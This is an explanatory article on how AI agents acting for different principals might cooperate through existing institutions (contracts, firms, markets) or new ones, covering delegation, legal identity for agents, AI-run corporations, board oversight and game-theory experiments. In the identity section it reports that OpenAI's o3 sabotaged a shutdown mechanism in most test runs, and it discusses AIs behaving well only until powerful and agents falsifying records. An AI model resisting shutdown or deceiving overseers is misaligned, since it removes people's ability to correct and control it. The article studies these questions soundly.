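# Prosaic and nonprosaic cooperation among AI systems

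## What do "prosaic" and "nonprosaic" cooperation mean?

Prosaic and nonprosaic cooperation are two ways in which AI systems acting for different people might work together. In prosaic cooperation, the systems use arrangements that people already have, such as contracts, firms, markets and elections. In nonprosaic cooperation, they use arrangements that people could not use before and that AI makes possible, or at least practical. Both terms come from an online forum discussion and are rarely used elsewhere. More has been written about the underlying questions, mostly under the headings of delegation and cooperative AI.

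Suppose a bakery chain buys its flour through an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal. The agent negotiates with a mill's sales agent, the two sign a supply contract, and the bakery sues if the flour never arrives. This is prosaic cooperation, because everything except the use of software to negotiate has long been part of trade between people. Now suppose that before agreeing to anything, the two agents share their program code, and each checks whether the other's code will lead it to keep the bargain. An agreement that depends on such a check would be nonprosaic, because human buyers have never been able to inspect a seller's mind in this way.

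### Delegation and its four forms

The bakery and the mill are *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf AI systems act. Much of the vocabulary for situations like theirs comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). *ARCHES* is about the risk of human extinction, but its vocabulary applies equally well to everyday cases like this one. It treats the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which some humans want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. This framing keeps the humans responsible and avoids the question of whether an AI system has a "perspective" of its own.

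Critch and Krueger argue that delegation to AI systems goes well when people keep three abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, which debuggers and tools for visualising neural networks help with today. *Instruction* is the ability to convey what the system should do, whether through code, recorded data or typed requests. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command when the other two have failed, for instance by shutting the system down or taking it apart. Critch and Krueger separate control from instruction because pulling the plug overrides every other channel of instruction, though they concede that it could be considered an instruction too.

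Critch gave a simpler version in a September 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. If Alice delegates to Bob, comprehension is information passing from Bob to Alice, instruction is information passing from Alice to Bob, and control is Alice taking the job back.

The forms of delegation differ in how many humans and how many AI systems take part. The number of humans always comes first:

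- **Single-single:** one person or organisation delegates to one system. A lawyer has an assistant answer her routine email.
- **Single-multi:** one principal delegates to several systems. A retailer runs separate agents for prices, stock and advertising.
- **Multi-single:** several principals share one system. Three towns let one program manage the reservoir they all drink from.
- **Multi-multi:** several principals delegate to several systems that interact, as the bakery and the mill do.

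Critch began using these labels in 2018, in a course he taught at Berkeley, because his students kept switching between scenarios without noticing. Some ambiguity remains. For example, a company counts as a single human stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but Critch and Krueger don't say when that is the case.

Critch and Krueger expect single-single delegation of powerful AI to be short-lived, a view they call the *multiplicity thesis*. Once one stakeholder can delegate effectively to such a system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers can also earn money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to reproduce what the system does. If the thesis is right, the multi-multi case will arrive soon after the single-single case is solved.

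Most researchers speak of *alignment*, roughly the task of getting an AI system to do what its principal wants. The word has a fairly clear meaning when there is one person and one system, but Critch doubts that it does when there are many of each, which is a reason to speak of delegation instead. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes the usual picture as an extremely simplified story about one big agent called the humans and another called the AIs. Real people disagree about what they want. Some would accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a doubled lifespan, and others would find the offer frightening. A system serving all of them therefore has no single set of values to match.

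It is also unclear what it would mean for several AI systems to be aligned. *ARCHES* suggests it might mean that each system does what its own stakeholder wants, or that all of them together produce a good result. One can easily happen without the other. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* reproduces this passage. In that essay, Critch also imagines a world full of busy AI systems in which some people grow poor very fast while others grow rich very fast. He asks, "Did we align the AIs with the humans?" and answers that it is aligned for some of them.

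Defining an aligned system as one that follows a rule combining everybody's preferences is coherent, but it moves the disagreement to the choice of rule, because people with different interests will favour different rules. Critch sees alignment as one part of most delegation problems, but he objects that it leaves out what happens between the principals.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Interactions between principals can go badly even when every AI system serves its own principal perfectly. Critch's examples include pollution, which he calls a big prisoner's dilemma between countries, and lane changes by rival companies' self-driving cars, which might try to intimidate each other to get ahead. The lane changes can be treated as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company has its cars either give way or push in. The payoffs here are invented, with company A's listed first and higher numbers better.

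| | B gives way (cooperates) | B pushes in (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pushes in (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's cars give way, A gets 3 by giving way too and 5 by pushing in. If B's cars push in, A gets 0 by giving way and 1 by pushing in. So A does better by pushing in whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore push in and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by both giving way.

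When both companies push in, the outcome is what game theorists call an *equilibrium*, because neither company can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A company that switched to giving way would drop from 1 to 0. The outcome in which both give way is not an equilibrium, because either company could go from 3 to 5 by pushing in. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from 5, 0 to 3, 3 would not be, because the company that had pushed in would lose 2, even though the total would rise from 5 to 6. The game belongs to a wider class called *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

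Better single-single alignment does not help, because each fleet already did exactly what its owner wanted. A promise does not help much either, since a company that has promised to give way still gets 5 for breaking its word and 3 for keeping it. The companies need a *credible commitment*, a promise that others have reason to believe.

A contract with a penalty can make giving way the better choice. Suppose each company pays a fine larger than 2 whenever its cars push in. Pushing in now brings less than 3 against a company that gives way, and less than −1 against a company that also pushes in, where giving way would have brought 0. Each company therefore does better by giving way, whatever the other does. The fine changes the consequences of the companies' choices but not what they want. A rule or piece of infrastructure that works like this is called a *cooperation mechanism*.

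But contracts have what economists call *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, negotiating an agreement and enforcing it. In this example, cooperation raises each company's payoff from 1 to 3. If the contract costs each company more than that gain of 2, rational companies will not sign it and will keep pushing in.

### The exchange that named the terms

The forum discussion began with someone who found multi-multi delegation very hard to think about and was collecting opinions on it to examine. One of the few collected was that researchers should solve the single-single case and then ask the resulting aligned superintelligence to solve multi-multi. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch grants that such a plan is logically valid but expects political conflict to overtake it. Another opinion was that technical people would have nothing suitable to work on until somebody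 had reduced the problem to the theory of nonlinear systems, though the asker said they knew of only one person who believed this.

A participant replied that the natural starting point for a world of many AIs and many humans is that the AIs coordinate as people do today, by signing contracts, founding companies with many shareholders, voting in democracies and so on. My AI and yours might sign a contract. A voter might have an AI delegate that casts the vote, or one that only advises on it. Collective bodies might also deploy AIs. A firm could appoint an AI chief executive overseen by its board, or a government agency could have an AI enforce regulations while the bureaucracy supervises it.

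These arrangements can be nested. In the reply's most elaborate example, a firm whose shareholders are AIs deploys an AI that signs contracts with other firms' AIs. Other AIs enforce those contracts, supervised by a process the contracts define. Although the parties are AIs, every part of this arrangement has a counterpart in commerce today. The participant called this picture a default and was mostly interested in how it might fall short or prove impractical.

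Critch and Krueger had already considered a hope close to this default, that people could coordinate their use of powerful AI by non-technical means. They cited the Montreal Protocol in its favour, a treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals that countries signed only 14 years after the damage was discovered. They declined to predict whether such successes would happen again, and recommended thinking through the technical side of multi-multi delegation in advance.

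The reply then covered new forms of cooperation. People might need them to cope with new problems or the pace that AI introduces, or might prefer them to what they have now. The examples fall into two groups.

One group concerns novel ways of overseeing a shared AI, as opposed to having it answer to a board or a ministry. The AI might pursue a goal that merges the utility functions (numerical descriptions of what each person wants) of all its principals, or an idealised version of their collective wishes, such as what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

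The other group depends only on some kinds of AI labour being very cheap, which could make currently impractical mechanisms practical. AI systems could write far more contracts than people do and negotiate them with almost no delay. Citizens could vote directly on many more government decisions. Overseers could examine an agent's work less often but much more carefully, which would cut *agency costs*, the losses a principal suffers because someone else is doing the work. The participant also thought people should start designing such arrangements before AI systems become better than people at designing them, but others dispute this.

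The asker replied with names for the two groups. Systems that replicate cooperation as people know it would be engaged in prosaic cooperation, and systems that create new forms of it would be engaged in nonprosaic cooperation. The asker used "cooperation" as shorthand that also covered coordination, competition, negotiation and compromise, so two AI agents bidding against each other at an auction are engaged in prosaic cooperation even if neither helps the other.

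The asker did not explain the terms, but they probably echo *prosaic AI alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano's phrase for aligning advanced AI built with roughly the methods people already know, without some new insight into the nature of intelligence. "Prosaic" in both phrases means using something familiar. In Christiano's phrase this is the technique for building the AI, while in the forum's phrase it is the institution the AI works through. An AI of wholly unfamiliar design that signs an ordinary lease is therefore still engaged in prosaic cooperation.

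One participant in the discussion suggested that the multi-multi case is hard because it contains four problems. Two of them, finding out what a person wants and making sure the AI pursues it, already exist with one person and one AI. More people add the problem of social choice, or combining many preferences into one decision. More AIs serving different people add game theory, since the systems can end up in spirals of mutual defection like the one between the car companies. Another participant thought that studying multi-single and single-multi delegation would deal with most of this, leaving little that is unique to multi-multi. The asker was not sure, and the thread did not settle the question.

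### Cooperative AI

Most research on these questions is called cooperative AI. The field's founding paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. According to GovAI's web summary, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation to support research on the problems it describes.

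Dafoe and colleagues take what the parties want as given. They leave the problem of making an AI system want what its principal wants largely to alignment research. They call this problem "vertical" because one party is clearly the superior. Their field focuses on "horizontal" coordination between several principals whose preferences all count. Bargaining, trust and commitment matter much more there than between one person and her assistant.

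The scope for cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap. Under pure common interest, whatever benefits one party benefits the others, while under pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. Situations in between, such as the prisoner's dilemma, involve mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. With a third player, at least two of the three can usually find something to gain together, if only against the remaining one.

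Machine learning research had nevertheless concentrated on pure conflict, with chess, Go and two-player poker as its most prominent examples. Using keywords as a rough proxy, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to research on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

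Cooperation can be harmful, as when two players gang up on a third. Two sellers who could undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they escape it by fixing prices, their customers pay more. Cooperation that benefits its participants but harms others is *collusion*, and both prosaic and nonprosaic methods can enable it. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and coercion among the dangers of the research they recommend.

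Their programme includes both familiar and new forms of cooperation, though they do not divide it that way. Later examples also include both. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *What would success look like* mentions algorithms for dividing goods fairly, machine learning that designs more efficient taxes, and language models that mediate between people to help them find consensus. People have mediated disputes since ancient times, so a program that mediates between two neighbours takes on a familiar human role, but one that mediates between all the residents of a city at once is harder to classify.

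### Where the line falls

The distinction is easiest to apply when an AI fills a human role and leaves the surrounding arrangement unchanged, as when an AI chief executive answers to a board. This is prosaic cooperation on any reading. But a role can keep its name while its substance changes. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines companies whose directors all send AI delegates to board meetings, which then take place every five seconds. Such a company would still formally have a board, but no human could follow what it does, and shareholders probably couldn't object to a decision before the board had made several hundred more.

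A known mechanism is harder to classify as prosaic or nonprosaic when it becomes practical for new uses. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car in heavy traffic that wants to cross several lanes. Another driver would make room if the first car committed to moving on rather than stopping in the gap. Human drivers cannot practically make that commitment binding, and a few seconds of someone's time would not justify the effort of drawing up a contract. Two AI drivers might agree on terms, including a small penalty for breaking them, before either car had moved a metre.

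The forum reply counts such cases among the new forms of cooperation, but this could reasonably be disputed. The agreement between the cars has an offer, an acceptance and a penalty for breach, so it is a contract, which is an old form of cooperation. Printed forms and electronic signatures also made contracts cheaper, and people didn't call the result a new form of cooperation. If a firm that signs a thousand contracts a day is doing something prosaic and a firm that signs ten million is not, it is also difficult to say where between those numbers the change happens.

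The car company example provides the best defence of the reply's classification. Cooperation would raise each company's payoff from 1 to 3, before the cost of a contract. If a contract costs each company 2.5, neither signs and both stay at 1. If the cost falls to 0.1, both sign and each ends up with 2.9. The fall in cost has the same effect on the two companies as the invention of contracts would have had, because a contract that costs more than it gains them is effectively unavailable, even if the law allows it.

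This seems right about outcomes, though the objector seems right about rules. The difference affects how far existing evidence applies. Much of what people know about how contracts and votes go wrong should carry over to cheap contracts and frequent votes, but not all of it will, because speed and number can produce failures of their own. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a violent stock market disturbance. Buying and selling shares was a prosaic activity, but the crash arose from how competing firms' trading algorithms interacted.

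The remaining mechanisms, such as the exchange of program code between the bakery's agent and the mill's, need a property that no human party has. Dafoe and colleagues expect cooperation between machines to differ markedly from cooperation between people, but several of the differences they list are matters of degree: faster communication, quicker strategic responses and closer adherence to rational decision-making. People have all of these to some extent, but they cannot show others the procedure by which they will decide, or make an exact copy of themselves to negotiate for them. Auditors and character references provide a little of the same assurance, but a reference describes how someone behaved in the past, whereas a readable program can show what the agent will do next. Contract law, company law and elections all developed among parties who could not read each other's decision procedures,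 so their record is a much weaker guide to mechanisms that depend on doing so.

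## What do contracts, firms and markets need before AI agents can use them?

Contracts, firms and markets rely on certain facts about the people who use them. A supplier who breaks a promise in March is still the same supplier in June. Whoever signs for a company has its permission, or at least appears to. A court can seize an owner's assets, and events move slowly enough for people to notice and stop a mistake. An AI agent may meet none of these conditions, so even prosaic cooperation needs some new infrastructure.

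Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe persistent identity, even for people, as a legal construct that developed once trade and cities brought strangers together. The Qin rulers of China imposed surnames so that they could tax and conscript people, and Athens let only registered citizens own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. This gives strangers a reason to sign contracts with them, but AI agents have no equivalent system yet.

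### One order of flour

The bakery chain from the previous section wants a year's supply of flour, and its agent starts looking for a seller. Software standards for this step already exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI model to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers exchange messages and tasks. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. But the seller writes this card itself. The bakery's agent can also check the mill's website certificate, but that doesn't show that the mill has authorized the agent to sell forty tonnes of flour.

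People solve this problem with paperwork and phone calls. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how a bank checks a small company before lending to it. The bank looks the company up in the state register, finds out who manages it and contacts them, sometimes asking for notarised documents or a board resolution. An AI agent has no manager to phone, and its name may do little to identify it. In the article's invented opening story, a householder lets an assistant speed up the wifi, and a swarm of agents from several makers then connects the house to a defence contractor's network. The logs list a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that nobody will claim, and some of the other agents stopped running months ago.

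The mill's agent needs to check whether the bakery's agent has authority to place the order. The law on acting for others distinguishes *actual authority*, which the principal (here, the bakery) has given the agent, from *apparent authority*, which the principal has led outsiders to believe the agent has. Suppose the bakery appoints a head buyer and privately forbids her to spend more than $10,000. A mill that knows only her title can usually hold the bakery to a larger order, because outsiders don't generally have to investigate unless something looks wrong. This works because people in the trade know roughly what a head buyer does, but no such custom exists yet for software that places orders.

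Software engineers have a partial substitute in OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access. A program receives a token that works only for certain actions and for a limited time, and the issuer can revoke it. The bakery could give its agent one token for reading invoices and another for placing orders up to a limit. But a mill that has never dealt with the bakery has no public register where it can look up that limit.

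A token also doesn't establish what the bakery wanted the agent to do. Hadfield and Koh expect instructions to become more general, such as "go make $1 million", and doubt that users will have reliable ways to control how an agent carries them out. An agent told to keep flour costs down might sign a three-year contract just before prices fall. The token would prove that the agent was able to place the order, but the bakery could still argue that it never asked for a contract like that.

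Signing the contract is the easiest step. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The drafters regarded such a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the contract binds the bakery and the mill rather than their agents. This suited the ordering systems of the time, which followed rules people had written. Arbel and colleagues argue that today's agents make countless decisions that no human conceives of, reviews or ratifies. The contract is still valid, but the bakery and the mill have more room to dispute it afterwards.

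For payment, the bakery gives the agent limited access to the bakery's own bank account, since the agent cannot own one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed "mandates", records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Sellers and payment companies can check a mandate and use it as evidence if the user later denies the order. Arbel and colleagues expect that owners will also want to keep an agent's money apart from their own, because few would trust it with everything they have. A company can already do a simple version of this by opening a separate account with a small balance.

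Now suppose the flour arrives late and with too little protein. Long-standing business partners often settle such problems without going to court, perhaps with a discount on the next invoice. Economists call these informal understandings *relational contracts*. They work because both sides value future business and share norms that fill the gaps in the written terms. An agent trained to get the lowest price per tonne may not value future business or share those norms. Hadfield and Koh therefore ask how to build agents that understand such norms, and whether agents need record-keeping or some form of money to compensate each other.

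Records support cooperation because future partners can see an agent's bad behaviour and punish it. But a permanent blacklist might punish an agent for a single accident, and long records can send all the business to a few agents with favourable histories. Agents might also erase or falsify their records.

The bakery can sue the mill under existing law, because the mill is an ordinary company with a registered address and a bank account. Existing institutions can therefore handle most of a deal between two established companies, but they leave the largest gaps when the parties are strangers. If the "mill" turns out to be only an agent whose owner is abroad, penniless or unknown, the bakery may win its case and recover nothing.

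### Thin and thick identity

Hadfield and Koh see two ways to assign legal responsibility for what an agent does. One is to require every agent that enters a transaction to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But legal systems rarely hold people liable for events they could not foresee or control. Even strict product liability, which does not require proof of fault, has exceptions for unforeseeable causes. The other way is to give agents legal personhood, as the law does for corporations. An agent could then be sued in its own name, but suing it would be pointless unless it had assets for a court to seize.

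Arbel and colleagues separate the two questions behind these routes. *Thin identity* connects an AI's act to the human who answers for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick identity* identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with reasonably coherent goals. They consider thin identity necessary but insufficient. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, whose managers may have had no way of knowing it would happen, and not the employee, who could have prevented the murders by not committing them. Similarly, if an owner chose and supervised an AI agent carefully, penalizing the owner deters very little, and penalizing the agent might deter more.

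But the penalty has to fall on the right unit, and it is hard to say what that unit is for AI systems. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy whenever either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

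Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. When Palisade Research tested whether models would resist being shut down, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The models might instead just be reacting to dramatic wording.

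### The Algorithmic Corporation

Their solution to both problems is the *Algorithmic Corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public record would list its owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once recorded there. When someone sets up an A-corp, at least one AI would receive a private cryptographic key, and the law would treat anything the AI signs with it as an act of the A-corp.

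The key's holder could give other AIs tokens with narrower authority. If the bakery owned an A-corp, the AI in charge might let one assistant ask for quotes and another place orders of up to $10,000. The mill's agent would check each signature and limit against a public registry, probably in well under a second, and an order for $12,000 would fail. The registry would show the actual limits, so the mill would no longer have to guess about apparent authority. The A-corp could not disown a validly signed order by blaming a rogue assistant, because the law would not recognise any actor smaller than the A-corp.

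An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had put in. A court could still reach their personal assets if they had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. A human who directly ordered wrongdoing would have no protection. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept stricter rules if they proved necessary.

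All this establishes thin identity. For thick identity, they expect A-corps to organize themselves. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the AI in charge of an A-corp has a strong reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals. If it chooses badly, the others will spend the A-corp's assets on their own projects and the company will run out of money. The surviving A-corps should be those whose members want roughly the same things. A court could then influence whatever controls an A-corp by fining the A-corp, without first working out how many agents it contains.

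Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption of A-corps would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer prefers not to know who the other party is. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act publicly only through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check the credentials. They point out that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations in which software replaces some human management.

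Some legal scholars object to the whole approach. Lynn LoPucki argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, because he thinks such businesses would be useful mostly for crime and might register wherever regulation is weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could control access to American markets and computing power, which would work only if whoever provided that access checked credentials reliably. Maarten Herbosch thinks the case for legal personhood is weak because agents are too limited and need to consult humans too much. Arbel and colleagues call this dated, citing measurements by the research group METR showing that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every seven months.

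Another objection is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument requires only goal-directed behaviour. But a fine today will deter an agent tomorrow only if its goals stay the same, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite one study in which language models behaved much like textbook agents with consistent preferences, and another that challenges the idea that their preferences are stable. Arbel and colleagues can still appeal to selection, since a badly organised A-corp should eventually go bankrupt. But these bankruptcies leave creditors unpaid, and selection only removes companies that lose money. A company that harms people can stay profitable unless its victims sue and win.

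An AI might also behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and an A-corp would help it gather resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues respond that authorities could see and confiscate those resources, and that a lawful way to earn them would make rebellion less attractive. They admit in a footnote that a human owner might take the profits as dividends and close the company, which would leave the AI with much less to lose. Fines also do little to deter an AI that needs only one harmful act to reach its goal, because it would have no use for its assets afterwards. The article lists such one-shot catastrophes among the objections it will address, but never answers them directly.

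Finally, successful A-corps might come to own much of the economy and gradually push people out of power. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the gains from automation might go to a few AI companies. They expect that people could still vote, regulate AI and tax A-corps. But those who fear gradual disempowerment doubt that people will keep political control after losing economic control.

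The registry seems much easier to defend than the rest of the proposal, because it would be useful whether or not AIs respond to fines. The mill could use it to check who is responsible for an order and how much the agent may spend.

### What a board needs to oversee an AI chief executive

An AI could also take over one job inside an ordinary company, such as chief executive. Delaware law, which governs many American corporations, requires directors to be natural persons, so those corporations would still need human boards. To oversee the AI effectively, the directors would need the three abilities that Critch and Krueger consider necessary for delegation.

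Comprehension is difficult because a board learns much of what it knows from the chief executive it is supposed to supervise. Directors would need records of the AI's decisions that the AI could not edit, and staff able to interpret them. The board's instructions would include firm limits on what the AI can commit the company to, perhaps enforced through tokens like the ones above. To keep control, the board must be able to cancel the AI's credentials at once and have someone ready to run the company the next morning. Another copy of the same model would be a poor replacement because it would probably make the same mistakes.

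It is less clear whether directors should have the last word on every decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which people and machines check a decision one after another. Each checker's score is the probability of correcting an existing error divided by the probability of introducing a new one, and checkers with higher scores should decide later. Hadfield and Koh think humans probably belong at the end for now, but that this isn't inevitable. If an AI eventually scored higher than the directors, having them routinely correct its decisions would make those decisions worse on average, though the company might still want the directors to be able to dismiss the AI.

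Human chief executives can also withhold information from a board, and AI advice may give them more reason to. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, a chief executive works to find a possible deal and then has to judge whether it is worth doing, which she sometimes cannot do. She can ask the board for help, but this reveals her weakness. With probability π the board is "tough" and replaces her, and she loses B, the private benefit of keeping the job. Shareholders choose π, which represents the board's independence, and w, the bonus she receives if the deal succeeds.

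Let q be the probability that the board solves the problem. If she asks for help, she can expect qw in bonus and keeps her job with probability 1 − π, so asking is worth qw + (1 − π)B. If she stays quiet, she gets no bonus but certainly keeps the job, which is worth B. She will therefore ask only if

qw ≥ πB.

Now give her an AI adviser that solves the problem with probability κ. Staying quiet is then worth κw + B, and she will ask the board only if

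(q − κ)w ≥ πB.

The left side has shrunk, so shareholders who want her to keep talking to the board have to reduce π. In Ferreira and Li's example, the board solves 60% of the problems she cannot, and the AI solves 20%. With the example's other values, their formulas give a board that is tough 50% of the time without AI and about 28% with it. Her bonus also falls, from 0.040 to 0.033 in the model's units, because a safer job makes her willing to work for less. She ends up no better off, and the company loses because it keeps weak chief executives for longer.

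AI that improves the chief executive's skills has the same effect on independence and pay, but it raises profits because she solves more problems herself. Giving AI to the directors partly offsets the effect on independence and pay. To reverse it, AI would have to improve the directors' skills considerably more than hers.

Ferreira and Li offer no data on what boards have done, and their result depends on their assumptions. In their model, the board gives better advice than the AI, and nobody can be sure beforehand whether the AI's answer is right. The board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive before the deal's results are known, and the company cannot promise her pay beyond one period. The company also cannot stop her from consulting the AI secretly. This last assumption is plausible for someone with a phone, but if the board could see her questions, consulting the AI would reveal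 her weakness too, and much of its advantage would disappear.

An AI chief executive might be easier to supervise in this respect, since a company can record everything the AI does. It would also have no reason to hide its failures if it did not care about keeping the job, but the shutdown experiments with o3 suggest that boards should not assume it won't care.

### Markets and the sandbox economy

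Markets add the problem of speed. The flash crash of 2010 wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI agents did much more of the world's buying and selling. They use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other, and classify such economies along two dimensions.

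The first is *origin*. People might build a sandbox economy deliberately, for example to test agents safely, or one might emerge as more companies adopt agents. The second is *permeability*, or how much events inside the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa. A laboratory market with play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. If agents start buying flour from ordinary mills with ordinary dollars, the sandbox is emergent and fully permeable, which just means that agents are taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people change course. Some separation could also arise by accident, if people and agents found it awkward to trade with each other.

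They would prefer a deliberately designed economy with some insulation and suggest, among other ideas, a separate currency for agents. The bakery could exchange dollars for agent credits under rules that regulators supervise. If a bidding war between agents drove up the price of flour in credits, the exchange rules could slow the spread of damage to the bakery's other accounts. A completely sealed market would be useless, though, because the bakery needs real flour.

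No company can create this insulation alone. A mill that refuses dollars from agents loses sales to a mill that accepts them, so the economy stays permeable. If both mills would prefer a barrier, they face a social dilemma. Tomašev and colleagues similarly call permeability a collective property, because it results from many people's choices and changing it requires them to coordinate.

Agents could also use credits to settle conflicts between their principals. In one scenario in the paper, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares more about it, so her assistant pays the other to give way, and the other assistant saves the credits for something its user wants more. Tomašev and colleagues imagine such bargaining growing into "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading. This might satisfy more people, but it could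 also widen inequality, since early studies suggest that more capable agents get better deals for their users.

Slower trading would not fix errors that many agents share. Hadfield and Koh point out that when agents misjudge what their users want, market prices can still be accurate, provided that each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. These conditions fail if thousands of buyers use the same model and it favours one marketplace. Prices then stop reflecting what people want, even if every payment is valid and every agent has a registered owner. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents for fields such as finance, much as they license some professions, or let agents trade only on approved platforms.

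A separate currency also offers only limited protection. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends on how much of the economy passes through the sandbox. If most bakeries bought their flour there, a crash among the agents would stop deliveries, and people would run short of bread even if the agents used a separate currency.

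## How well do current AI agents cooperate under familiar rules?

With the registries and credentials described above, the bakery's agent and the mill's agent could each check whom the other represented, but they would still have to choose to cooperate and be able to do it. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play small games against each other for points.

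In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first comparison of several cooperation mechanisms on the same models and games. They told each model to maximise its own points and first let the models play without any mechanism. The newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, cooperated more often, in about half of its decisions, but it kept its money about 80% of the time in a game about contributing to a common fund.

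The main results come from four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the *public goods game*, three players each decide whether to pay one unit into a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. A player gets back only half of each unit it pays in, so each is tempted to keep its money, but if all three pay, each ends up with 1.5 units instead of 1. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers choose a price between $2 and $5, and each gains by undercutting the other by a dollar until both are down to $2. In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to hand more money to a business that will quadruple it but may not share the returns. The averages exclude a fifth game, the stag hunt, which served as a check. Cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so the players only have to settle on it.

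### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The study tests prosaic cooperation, since all four of its mechanisms have counterparts in ordinary life. The two car companies from the first section can illustrate each mechanism. Each company gets 3 if both give way and 1 if both push in. If only one pushes in, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Under *repetition*, the same two companies meet repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, so that they meet five times on average. Each company gives way until the other pushes in, and from then on always pushes in. If both do this, each can expect 5 × 3 = 15. A company that pushes in from the first round on gets 5, then 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, for a total of 9. With these payoffs, giving way is better whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

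Under *reputation*, the companies meet a new partner each round and can look up how that partner has behaved. Tewolde and colleagues tested Reputation−, which shows the partner's own recent rounds, and Reputation+, which also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, and so on further back. In theory the extra detail is useful, because a car that pushed in may have been exploiting a polite driver or punishing a rude one, and Reputation− doesn't show which.

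*Mediation* lets a company hand its decision to a third party whose plan is public. The mediator might plan to have both companies' cars give way if both delegate, and to have a company's cars push in if it delegates alone. Under this plan, A never does worse by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator has A's cars push in, which A would have done anyway.

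*Contracting* lets the players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator an amount *t*. If B gives way, the payment works like the fine in the first section, and A does better by giving way too if *t* is more than 2. If B pushes in, A gets *t* by giving way and 1 by pushing in, so giving way is better if *t* is more than 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes giving way the better choice whatever the other company does. With a payment of 3, the game looks like this:

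| | B gives way | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A pushes in** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The contract doesn't change the total in each cell, because the payment only moves points from one company to the other. If both companies respond sensibly, neither pays.

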